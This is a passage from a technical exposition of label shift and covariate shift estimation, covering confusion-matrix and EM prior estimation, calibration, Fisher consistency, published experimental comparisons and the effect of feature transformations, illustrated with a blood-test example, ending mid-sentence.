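In *Fisher consistency for prior probability shift*, Tasche (2017) traces this formula to a 1966 paper by John Gart and Alfred Buck on screening tests in epidemiology. In machine learning, George Forman called it "adjusted classify and count" in 2008. In 2018, Zachary Lipton, Yu-Xiang Wang and Alexander Smola applied the general version to neural networks in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*. They called it black box shift estimation because it uses only the classifier's predictions. They also replaced p(ŷ = i | y = j) with the joint probability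 p(ŷ = i, y = j), so that solving the equations gives the importance weights directly.

With small samples, the formula can give impossible answers. If all 20 people in a sample are ill, there is a 12% chance that they all score high. If they do, the estimated share of ill people is (1 − 0.2)/0.7 = 114%.

### When the matrix is nearly singular

The formula divides by t − f, so a small difference between the two rates magnifies any error in r. For the blood test, the difference is 0.7. Among 1,000 people in the second region, the observed share of high scores has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, which becomes 2.2 points in the estimated share of ill people. If the test gave a high score to 55% of ill people and 45% of healthy people, the difference would be 0.1, and a standard error of 1.6 points in the observed share would become 16 points in the estimate.

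Errors in t and f grow in the same way. Tasche notes that t is hard to measure when class 1 is rare in the source, because it must be estimated from few cases.

With more classes, some estimates can be very inaccurate if the matrix is nearly singular, meaning that some change in the priors would barely affect the predictions. Suppose a classifier always recognises disease C but can barely tell A from B. It labels 52% of A cases as A and 48% as B, and does the reverse for B cases. If 30% of people in the target have A, 30% have B and 40% have C, the classifier will on average label 30% of people as A and 30% as B. If chance makes these shares 31% and 29%, solving the equations gives 55% for A and 5% for B. If they are 32% and 28%, the estimates are 80% and −20%. The estimate for C is 40% in every case, which is correct.

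In 2019, Kamyar Azizzadenesheli and colleagues introduced regularised learning under label shift (RLLS), which adds a penalty that keeps the weights close to 1 unless the data strongly support other values. The penalty makes the estimates more stable but biases them towards the source priors.

### Expectation-maximisation

The confusion matrix method ignores how confident the classifier is in each prediction. Saerens and colleagues use the posteriors themselves to find the priors that make the observed target features most probable. For a case with features x, the probability under candidate priors q(y) is

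$$\sum_y q(y)\,p(x\mid y)=p(x)\sum_y\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}\,p(y\mid x).$$

The factor p(x) doesn't depend on the candidate priors, so it is enough to maximise

$$\sum_{i}\log\sum_y\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}\,p(y\mid x_i)$$

over the target cases x_i. This requires only the source priors and a classifier that gives source posteriors. Nobody has to model the distribution of the features.

There is no general formula for the maximum, but the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm finds it by repeating two steps. The first step uses the current priors in the correction formula to calculate posteriors for all target cases. The second step averages these posteriors to get new priors. Saerens and colleagues start from the source priors. Tasche points out that Peters and Coberly had already studied the same algorithm in 1976.

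For the blood test in the second region, the algorithm proceeds as follows:

| Round | Current share ill | High scores expected at that share | P(ill given high) | P(ill given low) | New share ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.340 | 0.529 | 0.030 | 0.305 |
| 2 | 0.305 | 0.413 | 0.664 | 0.052 | 0.388 |
| 3 | 0.388 | 0.472 | 0.741 | 0.074 | 0.441 |
| 4 | 0.441 | 0.508 | 0.780 | 0.090 | 0.469 |
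| 5 | 0.469 | 0.528 | 0.799 | 0.100 | 0.484 |
| Limit | 0.500 | 0.550 | 0.818 | 0.111 | 0.500 |

In each round, the new share is 0.55 times the first posterior plus 0.45 times the second. The error roughly halves each round and is less than 0.001 after ten rounds. With a less informative test, the algorithm would take more rounds.

The result of the first round, 0.305, is the answer under covariate shift. The algorithm starts with q(y) = p(y), so every weight is 1 and the source posteriors are unchanged. The first round then averages them over the target features, which is also how one calculates the class prior under covariate shift. But under prior probability shift, an illness rate of 30.5% would produce only 41.3% high scores, and the laboratory found 55%. The later rounds close this gap. In *Factorizable joint shift revisited*, Tasche proves that the Kullback–Leibler divergence between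 the observed and expected feature distributions never increases from one round to the next. Stopping the algorithm early gives an answer between those for the two assumptions.

The function the algorithm maximises is concave in the priors, so every local maximum is a global one. Saerens and colleagues warn that the algorithm might stop at a local maximum, but that would be harmless here. The starting priors must all be positive, since a class that starts with a share of 0 keeps it. The estimates always lie between 0 and 1. For the 20 ill people who all score high, the algorithm converges to 100% instead of 114%.

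We can use the same likelihoods to test whether the priors have changed. If they haven't, twice the difference in log-likelihood between the estimated priors and the source priors approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. In the second region, the difference would typically become significant at the 5% level after about 20 scores. But the test assumes prior probability shift, so a covariate shift that raised the share of high scores to 55% would produce the same result.

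### Why calibration matters

A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match the observed frequencies. For example, of the cases it gives a probability of 0.3, 30% belong to the class. The EM algorithm treats the classifier's probabilities as true posteriors, so its estimates of the new class proportions can be badly wrong if the classifier isn't calibrated.

Suppose a classifier gives high scorers a 39.4% chance of being ill instead of 52.9%, and low scorers a 10% chance instead of 3.0%. Its average probability in the source is still 20%, and it still ranks people correctly. But in the second region, the algorithm's estimate of the proportion who are ill converges to 71% instead of 50%. The classifier's probabilities understate how strongly a high score indicates illness, so the algorithm estimates a higher proportion of ill people to account for the 55% who score high.

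Probabilities that are too extreme cause a different error. If the classifier gives every high scorer a probability of 1 and every low scorer a probability of 0, the correction formula can't change them. The algorithm then stops after one round at 55%, the share of people with high scores.

The confusion matrix method gives 50% with either classifier, as long as the cut-off for predicting "ill" lies between the two probabilities. It uses only the predicted classes and the classifier's error rates on labelled data.

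Saurabh Garg and colleagues explained how the confusion matrix method and the EM algorithm are connected in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020). The confusion matrix in effect recalibrates the classifier, because it replaces the classifier's own probabilities with the class frequencies among cases that receive the same prediction. This calibration is reliable but coarse, since it treats a case barely labelled as ill the same as one labelled ill with complete confidence. The EM algorithm can use this difference in confidence, but it needs a separate calibration step to make the probabilities trustworthy.

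For three or more classes, Lecestre (2026), in *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification*, distinguishes marginal calibration, which applies to each class's probability separately, from canonical calibration, which applies to all the probabilities together. Among cases to which a canonically calibrated classifier gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the three classes occur in those proportions. Lecestre proves that if the classifier is canonically calibrated, the maximum likelihood estimate, which the EM algorithm computes, converges to the true priors. The error shrinks almost as fast as $1/\sqrt{n}$, where n is the number of target cases. Lecestre found no such guarantee for marginal calibration.

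The theorem also requires the classifier's outputs to distinguish the classes. A classifier that gives every patient a 20% chance of illness is perfectly calibrated in the source population if 20% of patients there are ill, but the EM algorithm applied to its outputs will keep estimating 20% whatever the proportion in the new population.

### Fisher consistency

Tasche's 2017 paper proposes a minimum standard for these methods. An estimator is Fisher consistent if it gives exactly the right answer when applied to the whole population instead of a sample. In symbols, an estimator T of the prior of class 1 must satisfy

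$$T(Q)=Q(Y=1)$$

for every target distribution Q in a given family. Here the family contains all the targets related to the source by prior probability shift.

The confusion matrix method is Fisher consistent as long as t and f differ, and the EM algorithm is Fisher consistent if it uses the true source posteriors. Simply counting predictions is not Fisher consistent, because it gives 55% in the second region no matter how many people the laboratory tests.

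Tasche also examines CDE-Iterate, which Xue and Weiss proposed in 2009. It trains a classifier, counts its predictions for each class in the target data, reweights the two kinds of error to match those counts, and retrains the classifier. In earlier experiments it was at least as accurate as the confusion matrix method, but Tasche shows that it is not Fisher consistent.

The blood test is a counterexample. The first classifier labels high scorers as ill, which gives an estimate of 55%. If 55% of people are ill, the best cut-off for the source posterior falls from 0.5 to 0.17. That cut-off still separates high scorers, whose source posterior is 0.529, from low scorers, whose source posterior is 0.030. The second classifier therefore makes the same predictions as the first, and the estimate stays at 55%.

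Tasche uses Fisher consistency only to rule out methods, because it does not indicate how large the errors will be in a finite sample.

### Early experiments

Saerens and colleagues first compared the two methods on artificial data with 20 features. They trained neural networks on 500 cases from each of two classes and applied them to samples of 1,000 cases with different class proportions. The first three columns below give the true share of one class and each method's average estimate over ten runs. The last column gives the share that a plain count would produce for a classifier with a 10% error rate in each class, close to the networks' overall rate.

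| True share | EM | Confusion matrix | Plain count at 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.7% | 18.1% | 18% |
| 30% | 33.0% | 34.4% | 34% |
| 50% | 49.2% | 49.0% | 50% |
| 70% | 66.8% | 64.8% | 66% |
| 90% | 85.6% | 80.9% | 82% |

Saerens and colleagues concluded that the EM algorithm was clearly better than the confusion matrix method. But the confusion matrix estimates are almost the same as the plain counts, so the method was hardly correcting anything. This is probably because they measured the networks' error rates on the training data. Networks make fewer mistakes on training data than on new cases, so the measured rates were probably much too low. Held-out data would have given the method a fairer test.

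In a second experiment, the training set shrank in stages from 1,000 cases to 100, and the true share was 20%. On average, the EM algorithm overestimated the share by 3.3 percentage points and the confusion matrix method by 6.6. Reducing the target sample from 1,000 cases to 100 made little difference.

They also tested both methods on medical data. For a diabetes data set with a true share of 20%, the EM estimate was 24.8% and the confusion matrix estimate was 31.3%. Correcting the networks' outputs raised accuracy from 67.4% to 76.3% with the EM estimate and to 74.4% with the confusion matrix estimate, compared with 78.3% with the true priors.

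Latinne, Saerens and Decaestecker (2001) ran a harder test on a satellite image. They trained a logistic regression on 200 pixels from each of 11 types of land, then applied it to the other 1.44 million pixels. The true shares ranged from 29.7% for one kind of arable land to 0.1% for coniferous forest. The EM estimates were all within about two percentage points of the true shares. Correcting the outputs with these estimates reduced the error rate from 33.6% to 27.8%, compared with 27.5% when the true shares were used.

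This improvement came with more errors on the rare classes. The error rate for roads, which covered 0.7% of the image, rose from 32.2% to 75.9%. The classifier had previously treated all classes as equally common, and the correction made it predict rare ones much less often. The correction is the right choice if every misclassified pixel matters equally, but not if the main goal is to find roads.

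### Comparisons since 2020

In *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration Is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2020), Amr Alexandari, Anshul Kundaje and Avanti Shrikumar found that the EM algorithm did better than black box shift estimation and RLLS, but only after suitable calibration. Temperature scaling, which divides all of a network's scores by one number, was not enough. Bias-corrected methods also add a separate constant to each class's score. These constants matter because, if a classifier gives a class too much probability on average, the algorithm treats the excess as a change in the class's share.

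Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026) found the same pattern in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and drew 50 random sets of target proportions for each degree of shift. The results below are mean squared errors in the importance weights, in thousandths, for the most severe shift, where one or a few classes dominate the target. For these results, they used 2,500 labelled images to calibrate the classifier and estimate the confusion matrix.

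| Calibration | RLLS | EM | Incremental method |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.27 | 14.06 | 12.62 |
| Temperature scaling | 5.03 | 9.53 | 7.57 |
| Bias-corrected temperature scaling | 4.66 | 3.16 | 2.07 |
| Vector scaling | 4.07 | 0.89 | 0.78 |

Vector scaling, which gives each class its own multiplier and constant, reduced the EM algorithm's error by 94% but RLLS's error by only 23%. A plain count had an error of 50.1. The results for uncalibrated classifiers depend partly on how one calculates the weights. The table uses the method of Alexandari and colleagues, who divided each class's estimated target share by the classifier's average probability for that class in the source. When Zhang and colleagues divided by the actual class frequency instead, the EM algorithm did better than RLLS even without calibration.

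The last column is for the paper's own method. It first counts the classifier's most confident predictions. It then takes the other cases in order of decreasing confidence, corrects each prediction using the class shares counted so far, and adds the predicted class to the count. Finally, it uses the class shares from this pass as the priors to correct and count all the cases again.

With the two kinds of calibration that add a constant for each class, the incremental method was the most accurate on CIFAR-10. With temperature scaling alone, RLLS was still better than the incremental method. The incremental method also isn't Fisher consistent. Its final count gives everyone with the same blood test score the same label, so it can't give the correct answer of 50% in the second region. Zhang and colleagues assume an accurate classifier that is confident about most cases, and under that assumption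 a count of labels is nearly right.

The confusion matrix method can become very unstable when some classes are rare in training. In *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors*, Hu and Barria (2025) tested a version of it, black box shift estimation, on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and measured errors in the estimated priors by Kullback–Leibler divergence. When the rarest class had about a fifth as many training images as the most common, black box shift estimation had an error of 0.069 on the most uneven of five target sets, compared with 0.109 for the EM algorithm. When the rarest class had about a fiftieth as many, the error of black box shift estimation ranged from 0.646 to 2.264 across the five sets, while that of the EM algorithm stayed between 0.231 and 0.339.

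Hu and Barria also developed a version of the EM algorithm that adds a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over possible sets of class shares. When the rarest class had about a tenth as many training images as the most common one, this version reduced the estimation error on the most uneven target set from 0.190 to 0.079. Classification accuracy barely changed, from 63.4% to 63.3%.

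In each round, the method centres the Dirichlet distribution on the current estimate. This mainly slows the updates, because each new estimate is close to a weighted average of the old one and the one ordinary EM would give. The method starts from equal class shares and stops after a fixed number of rounds, so some of its advantage may come from stopping before its estimate has moved as far as ordinary EM's would.

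For data that arrive one case at a time, Hu and Barria update the priors after each new case. The computation each update needs depends on the number of classes, but not on how many cases have arrived. In the same test, this version had an error of 0.108, which was higher than their batch version's but lower than the ordinary EM algorithm's. Restraining the updates more strongly makes the estimates more precise but slower to react to a change.

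### Stray cases in the target

Lecestre also studies what happens when a share λ of the target cases comes from some unrelated distribution. If the classifier gives the true source posteriors, then with probability at least $1-e^{-\xi}$ the maximum likelihood estimate satisfies

$$C\,\lVert\hat q-q\rVert_1^2\le\lambda+\frac{k\log(n/k)+\xi}{n},$$

where the left side contains the sum of the absolute errors in the k priors, squared, and C is smaller when the classes are harder to distinguish. The bound depends on how many stray cases there are, but not on what they look like. For example, if a faulty machine gives high scores for 2% of the people in the second region whatever their health, the share of high scores rises from 55% to 55.9%, and the estimated share of ill people rises from 50% to 51.3%.

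Lecestre presents the result as support for the view of Saerens and colleagues that the EM algorithm is more robust than the confusion matrix method. But the result applies only to maximum likelihood, so it can't show that the confusion matrix method is worse. In this example, both methods give 51.3%. The constants in the proof are also so large that, with two classes, the bound on the fitted feature distribution falls below the largest possible error only at sample sizes above about 70 million.

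### Labels on a continuous scale

If the label is a number, such as blood pressure, we have to estimate a whole weight function w(y) = q(y)/p(y) instead of a few priors. It must satisfy

$$q(x)=p(x)\int p(y\mid x)\,w(y)\,dy$$

for every x. Very different weight functions can give almost the same result, because the integral averages out rapid changes in w. Small errors in the estimated distributions can therefore cause large errors in the weights, as with a nearly singular confusion matrix.

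*Survival analysis under label shift* (Zong, Ma and Van Keilegom, 2025) reviews the methods for this problem. Most estimate the weight function by making the two sides match as closely as possible, and some add a penalty to stabilise it. Lee and colleagues (2025) instead use a method that doesn't need accurate estimates of the weights. It allows both the model of the weights and the model of the label given the features to be wrong.

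Tasche's 2026 paper extends the EM algorithm to such labels. Starting from $w_0(y)=1$, each round calculates

$$h_n(x)=E_P[w_n(Y)\mid X=x],\qquad w_{n+1}(y)=w_n(y)\,E_P\!\left[\frac{q(X)/p(X)}{h_n(X)}\,\Big|\,Y=y\right].$$

The function $h_n$ is the ratio of target to source feature probabilities that the current weights would produce. If $h_n$ is too low for the feature values that usually accompany a label, that label's weight goes up. For the blood test, $h_0$ is 1, and the first new weight for ill people is 0.9 × 1.618 + 0.1 × 0.682 = 1.524. Their share is then 0.2 × 1.524 = 0.305, as before. Tasche proves that the fit to the target features never gets worse, but does not prove that the weights always converge.

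Zong and colleagues consider survival times, which are often censored. If a patient leaves a study after three years, researchers know only that the patient survived at least that long. The paper's example is the survival of transplanted livers, with privately insured patients as the source and patients covered by the American public programmes Medicaid and Medicare as the target. Zong and colleagues treat the target patients' survival times as unknown. They take the shorter survival in the target group as a sign that prior probability shift might apply, though covariate shift could also explain it.

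They assume that survival time T, given features Z, follows a model with a few unknown parameters θ in the target. Under prior probability shift, the source and target have the same distribution of features for any given survival time, so

$$p(z\mid t)=\frac{q(t\mid z;\theta)\,q(z)}{q(t)}.$$

Researchers can estimate the target parameters by maximising the likelihood of the source records. The calculation uses feature frequencies from the target patients and a Kaplan–Meier estimate of the distribution of source survival times. The Kaplan–Meier estimator counts censored patients as at risk until they leave the study. The method assumes that leaving is unrelated to survival time and to the features.

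Even unlimited data may not determine the parameters. In one example, the feature affects only the spread of log survival time around zero, so it carries information about how far a patient's log survival time is from zero but not about whether it is above or below. A target population with long survival times can therefore have the same features as one with short survival times. Zong and colleagues prove that the parameters are identifiable if the features vary in the target and the ratio between the models for any two different parameter values depends on the features. Several common survival models meet this condition.

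The error of this estimate shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n_0}$, where $n_0$ is the size of the smaller of the source and target samples, so with 500 source patients, substantial uncertainty would remain even with a million target patients.

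## What each assumption survives when features are dropped or transformed

People usually round measurements, leave out columns, or keep only a classifier's prediction instead of using every feature as it was measured. Each of these is a transformation T that replaces a case's features x with a value T(x) calculated from them. The prior probability shift assumption always holds after such a transformation if it held before, but the covariate shift assumption often doesn't.

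The proof for prior probability shift takes two lines. Let M be any set of values of T, and let $T^{-1}(M)$ be the set of feature values that T sends into M. Then

$$Q(T(X)\in M\mid Y=y)=Q(X\in T^{-1}(M)\mid Y=y)$$

$$=P(X\in T^{-1}(M)\mid Y=y)=P(T(X)\in M\mid Y=y).$$

The first and last steps only restate the event, and the middle step is the assumption itself. A classifier's prediction is one such transformation, so the confusion matrix method can work from the predictions alone.

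A transformation can still discard information that we need. In the example with three diseases, prior probability shift still holds if we drop the rash, but we can't determine the three shares from the score alone. Tasche notes that simplifying the features may increase the variance of the estimates even when the shares remain identifiable.

Merging classes has the opposite effect from dropping or transforming features. The covariate shift assumption still holds when we merge classes, because the probability of the merged class given the features is a sum of probabilities that haven't changed. The prior probability shift assumption may not hold, as in the example where ecologists grouped plankton species into broader classes.

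### How covariate shift breaks

Covariate shift can fail when a feature is dropped. In the simplest case, the only feature is dropped and the posterior becomes the class prior, so covariate shift would require the same share of ill people in both regions. When covariate shift holds for the blood test score, the shares are 0.2 and 0.305, so covariate shift fails once the score is dropped. It also fails if the only feature kept is irrelevant, such as the last digit of a patient's phone number.

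Merging feature values can also break covariate shift. Suppose that the laboratory's "high" category covers two levels, raised and very high, and that covariate shift holds for the three-level score:

| Score | Share of source | Share of target | P(ill given score) in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.030 |
| Raised | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Very high | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.900 |

If we merge the top two levels, the probability that a high scorer is ill is (0.24 × 0.375 + 0.10 × 0.9)/0.34 = 0.529 in the source, as before. In the target it is (0.25 × 0.375 + 0.30 × 0.9)/0.55 = 0.661, because a larger share of the high scorers there have very high scores. The share of ill people in the target is 37.7%. The earlier answer of 30.5% is correct only if covariate shift holds for the two-level score.

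In Tasche's example with a continuous feature, 30% of source cases belong to class 1. Within each class, the feature follows a bell curve with variance 1, centred on 1.5 for class 1 and 0 for class 0. In the target, the feature follows a single bell curve centred on 2.5, with the same overall variance as in the source. Under covariate shift, averaging the source posteriors over the target gives a class 1 share of about 76%.

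Suppose we instead keep only whether the feature exceeds some threshold, and treat the class probabilities above and below it as fixed. Tasche plots the resulting estimate for a range of thresholds, and it is too low at all of them. The highest estimate is about 65%, at a threshold near 1.7. The estimates are too low because target cases tend to have higher feature values than source cases on the same side of the threshold, so a larger share of them belong to class 1.

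### Sufficient transformations

T(X) is sufficient if, in the source, knowing T(X) is as good as knowing all the features for predicting the label:

$$P(Y=y\mid T(X)=T(x))=P(Y=y\mid X=x)\quad\text{for almost every }x.$$

Tasche (2022) proved that covariate shift carries over from X to T(X) for every target distribution that satisfies the support condition if and only if T(X) is sufficient.

To see why sufficiency is enough, write the target posterior given T(X) as an average:

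$$Q(Y=y\mid T(X)=t)=\frac{\sum_{x:\,T(x)=t}p(y\mid x)\,q(x)}{\sum_{x:\,T(x)=t}q(x)}.$$

The average runs over the posteriors at the feature values that T merges, each weighted by how common that value is in the target. If T(X) is sufficient, these posteriors are equal, so the weights make no difference.

For the other direction, suppose the target contains only the source cases whose features lie in a set H that has positive probability in the source. This is selection on the features, so covariate shift holds for X. If covariate shift always carries over to T(X), the share of class y in H must equal the average of P(Y=y | T(X)) over H. This must be true for every such H, so P(Y=y | T(X)) must equal the full posterior P(Y=y | X). In the three-level example, if H contains only the very high scores, 90% of people in the target are ill, but the prediction from the merged score would be 52.9%.

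The theorem corrects an earlier claim by Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019). *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* states that the posteriors given a transformation φ(X) agree in general "only if φ is invertible", meaning that X can be recovered from φ(X). Invertible transformations are sufficient, but so are many others. For example, if raised and very high scores carried the same risk of illness, merging them would be harmless even though the merge could not be undone. Their claim is right if the transformation has to work for every possible relationship between features and label, but Tasche's theorem concerns one given source. Tasche also points out that their formula divides by zero under their own assumption that φ(X) has a density.

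Sufficiency depends only on the source, so one can in principle test it without target labels. With two classes, the posterior P(Y=1 | X) is sufficient, so one number per case is enough however many features there are. But a classifier's score can be calibrated without being sufficient. For example, a classifier that gives every high scorer a 52.9% chance of illness is perfectly calibrated in the source, but its probabilities are too low in the target.

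A yes-or-no prediction can be sufficient only if the posterior takes at most two values. Tasche concludes that no such prediction is sufficient when at least one informative feature is continuous. This is usually true, but it fails in some cases, such as when the posterior jumps from 0.1 to 0.9 at a single cut-off.

Combining many yes-or-no predictions can still recover the class prior. Tasche suggests adapting "probing", a method that John Langford and Bianca Zadrozny published in 2005. The method trains a series of classifiers with different relative weights on false alarms and missed cases, so that each predicts "ill" when the posterior exceeds a different threshold between 0 and 1. Averaging the share of people predicted ill over evenly spaced thresholds gives the class prior, because the fraction of thresholds below a person's posterior equals that posterior. In the three-level example,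 everyone's posterior exceeds the thresholds below 0.030, 55% of people have posteriors above those from there to 0.375, and 30% have posteriors above those from there to 0.9. The average is 0.030 + 0.345 × 0.55 + 0.525 × 0.30 = 0.377, which is correct. Tasche had not tested the method on data.

### A weaker condition for one target

Sufficiency protects against every target that the source covers. For a single target, less is enough. In the 2023 paper, Tasche shows that under covariate shift

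$$Q(Y=y\mid T(X)=t)=\frac{E_P[w(X)\,\mathbf 1\{Y=y\}\mid T(X)=t]}{E_P[w(X)\mid T(X)=t]},$$

where $\mathbf 1\{Y=y\}$ is 1 for cases of class y and 0 for all others. This equals the source posterior given T(X) exactly when the weight and the class are uncorrelated among source cases with the same value of T(X). Tasche describes the condition as conditional independence, which is slightly more than the formula requires.

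The condition holds for any sufficient T(X). It also holds if the weight is constant among the cases that T merges, which is guaranteed when selection depends only on T(X). For example, if raised and very high scores had kept their ratio of 24 to 10 in the target, both would have a weight of 1.62, and merging them would be harmless. In other cases, checking the condition requires the weights for the full set of features, and Tasche warns that estimating them may be no easier than estimating the full posterior.

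### Features that nobody recorded

An unrecorded feature has the same effect as a dropped one. *Robustness to Spurious Correlations via Human Annotations* (2020) gives the example of a model that predicts heart disease from features such as obesity, trained on the general population and then used on recent smokers in a rehabilitation centre. The risk at a given degree of obesity differs between the two groups, so covariate shift fails. If smoking is the only unrecorded feature whose distribution changes, covariate shift holds once smoking is added to the features. Without smoking as a feature, one would have to allow for almost any change in the posterior, which would leave no basis for prediction.

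It therefore makes little sense to say that two populations are related by covariate shift without listing the features. Adding a feature can also break covariate shift. With no features, covariate shift requires only equal class priors, so two hospitals with the same rate of illness satisfy it, but they no longer do once the features include a test that is less accurate at one hospital. Tasche notes that if the reason for assuming covariate shift is causal, the list of required features may be long.

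Records can also fail to show that a value is missing. In *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift*, Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022) found that a healthcare provider's records listed only 40.5% as vaccinated among 121,329 adults tested for COVID-19. Public health data put the vaccination rate for adults in the region between 75.7% and 90.3%, with many of them probably vaccinated outside the hospital system. If the provider added a question about vaccination to its intake form, the recorded rate would rise suddenly without any change in patients' health.

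Suppose that 80% of patients are vaccinated but the records show only half of those vaccinations. Suppose also that severe illness affects 2% of vaccinated patients and 10% of the others. Two thirds of the patients with no recorded vaccination are then vaccinated, and 4.7% of this unmarked group become severely ill. Once the form captures every vaccination, the posterior probability of severe illness for unmarked patients rises to 10%.

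Zhou and colleagues prove that covariate shift holds if the features include indicators of which values are missing, provided that missingness is random or depends only on features that are always recorded. Without the indicators, neither covariate shift nor prior probability shift holds in general. The resulting errors can be large. In one of their examples, two features are copies of the same quantity, but the first is nearly always missing in the source and the second in the target. The best linear model for the source relies on the second feature, so in the target it does no better than guessing the average label. In another example, the source model can be arbitrarily worse than that guess.

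The problem is still solvable if values go missing at random and independently of one another. Comparing how often each feature is nonzero in the source and in the target then gives enough information to find the best target predictor, even if the missingness rates remain unknown.

### Representations made to look alike

Many neural-network methods transform the features into a representation φ(X) that has nearly the same distribution in the source and target, while keeping the error on source labels low. One such method, DANN, trains a second network to tell source cases from target cases and adjusts the representation until the second network does badly.

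If the class priors have changed, a perfectly aligned representation φ(X), meaning one with the same distribution in the source and the target, loses information about the class. Under covariate shift, it cannot be sufficient. A sufficient representation has the same posteriors in both domains, so if its distribution were also the same, the class priors would be equal. Under prior probability shift with two classes, an aligned representation contains no information about the class, because a change in the prior leaves the distribution of φ(X) unchanged only if that distribution is the same for both classes.

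If a transformation perfectly aligns the source and target features, a classifier that uses them predicts "ill" equally often in both populations. If 20% of people are ill in the source and 50% in the target, the classifier's error rates in the two populations must add up to at least 30 percentage points. This bound holds without either assumption.

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, prove a bound that also covers imperfect alignment. For labels that the features fully determine, the sum of the two error rates is at least

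$$\tfrac12\big(d_{JS}(P_Y,Q_Y)-d_{JS}(P_{\varphi(X)},Q_{\varphi(X)})\big)^2,$$

as long as the first distance is at least as large as the second. Here $d_{JS}$ is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a measure of the difference between two distributions that lies between 0 and 1. For the 20% and 50% above, with perfect alignment, the bound is only 3.7 percentage points, so it can greatly understate the problem. Citing a bound of this kind, *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) calls these methods "fundamentally flawed" when the class priors differ.

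Aligning the source and target feature distributions can make a classifier fail on the target even when the class priors are equal. In a counterexample from Zhao and colleagues, the source is spread evenly between −1 and 0, with class 1 in the upper half. The target is spread evenly between 1 and 2, with class 1 in the lower half. A rule that predicts class 1 between −0.5 and 1.5 makes no mistakes in either domain. Adding 1 to the source values and subtracting 1 from the target values spreads both evenly between 0 and 1. But class 1 is then the upper half in the source and the lower half in the target, so any classifier's source and target error rates add up to 100%.

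Johansson and colleagues show that the available data may not be enough to identify the good representation. The features in their example are the two coordinates of a point in a square, and the label depends only on whether the point is in the top or bottom half. The source occupies the top-left and bottom-right quarters, and the target occupies the other two. Each coordinate on its own has the same distribution in the source and the target, and each predicts the source labels perfectly. In the target, a classifier based on the vertical coordinate is always right and one based on the horizontal coordinate is always wrong.

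In both examples the source and target don't overlap, so the support condition fails. Johansson and colleagues argue that requiring equal distributions is often too strict when there is some overlap, and that a method should instead penalise the parts of the target that the source doesn't cover. In some of their examples, training on the source alone did better than alignment.

Zhao and colleagues also trained DANN on three sets of handwritten or photographed digits with different class proportions. In all four transfers, accuracy on the target rose rapidly in fewer than ten iterations and then gradually fell, while accuracy on the source kept rising. This pattern would be expected if aligning the representations later in training made the target labels harder to predict, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of unequal class priors from that of other differences between the datasets.

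### Weighting in a smaller space

A sufficient representation doesn't need to have the same distribution in the source and the target, because importance weights can correct for the difference. In *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026) learn a low-dimensional representation from labelled source cases, estimate the weights from its source and target distributions, and train a classifier with those weights.

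The new weight is the average of the original weights among source cases with the same representation:

$$w_T(t)=E_P[w(X)\mid T(X)=t].$$

If the representation is sufficient, replacing each weight with this average leaves the expected weighted loss unchanged and removes variation unrelated to the label. In the earlier example with 20 shifted Gaussian features, 1,000 source cases had an effective sample size of about 7. If only one feature affects the label, weighting on that feature alone raises the effective sample size to 779.

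The weights also become easier to estimate in fewer dimensions. Jiao and colleagues prove an upper bound on the excess error that shrinks roughly like $n^{-\beta/(2\beta+d)}$ with n cases of each kind, where d is the number of dimensions and β measures the smoothness of the functions involved. With β = 2, halving the bound takes about 4,096 times as much data in 20 dimensions, but only 8 times as much in 2.

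These gains depend on sufficiency. In the three-level example, merging the top two levels gives every high scorer a weight of 1.62, which again produces the wrong answer of 30.5%. Jiao and colleagues' general bound therefore includes extra terms for the information the representation loses and for any resulting difference between the source and target posteriors.

A nearly sufficient representation does limited harm if no weight is very large. Tavakoli and Bose (2026), in *What Should an Information Bottleneck Encoder Learn?*, measure the loss by the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the posterior given all the features and the posterior given the representation. They prove that, under covariate shift, the loss in the target is at most the loss in the source times the largest weight. Their proof uses the source posteriors in the target, so the bound also holds for anyone who does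 so in practice. Merging the top two scores loses 0.044 in the source and the largest weight is 3, so the bound is 0.131. The actual loss from using the source posteriors is 0.109.

Jiao and colleagues compared four methods on two artificial and four real data sets. The figures are the percentages of target cases that each method classified correctly.

| Data | Learned representation, weights from representation | Learned representation, weights from original features | Learned representation, no weights | Original features, weighted |
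|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle (artificial) | 97.0 | 96.4 | 95.2 | 95.7 |
| Moon (artificial) | 91.1 | 81.6 | 84.8 | 71.7 |
| Blood | 74.4 | 66.0 | 63.0 | 50.6 |
| Breast cancer | 92.2 | 90.6 | 90.6 | 89.1 |
| Haberman | 70.0 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 50.0 |
| Office-Caltech (photographs) | 68.9 | 67.2 | 66.7 | 37.0 |

The new method was the most accurate on all six, but some of the gaps are tiny. The breast cancer figures match 59, 58 and 57 correct answers out of 64, so the differences there may be only one or two test cases. On the Moon data, using weights from the original features did worse than using no weights.

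A further experiment used Office-Caltech, which contains photographs from four collections, with each collection in turn as the target and the other three as the source. The new method beat ten alternatives on every target when the networks were randomly initialised. With networks pretrained on a large photograph collection, it did 10 to 17 percentage points worse than ordinary training without correction on three of the four targets. Jiao and colleagues note that differences between the collections don't establish covariate shift, and that measuring how close the representations are to sufficient would help explain the results.

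## Deciding which of the two assumptions holds

In the second region, where 55% of people score high on the blood test, covariate shift implies that 30.5% are ill and prior probability shift implies 50%. The scores alone are seldom enough to choose between these answers.

### What unlabelled data can refute

If the support condition holds, unlabelled target data can never refute covariate shift. Whatever feature distribution q(x) the laboratory finds, multiplying it by the source posteriors gives a joint distribution,

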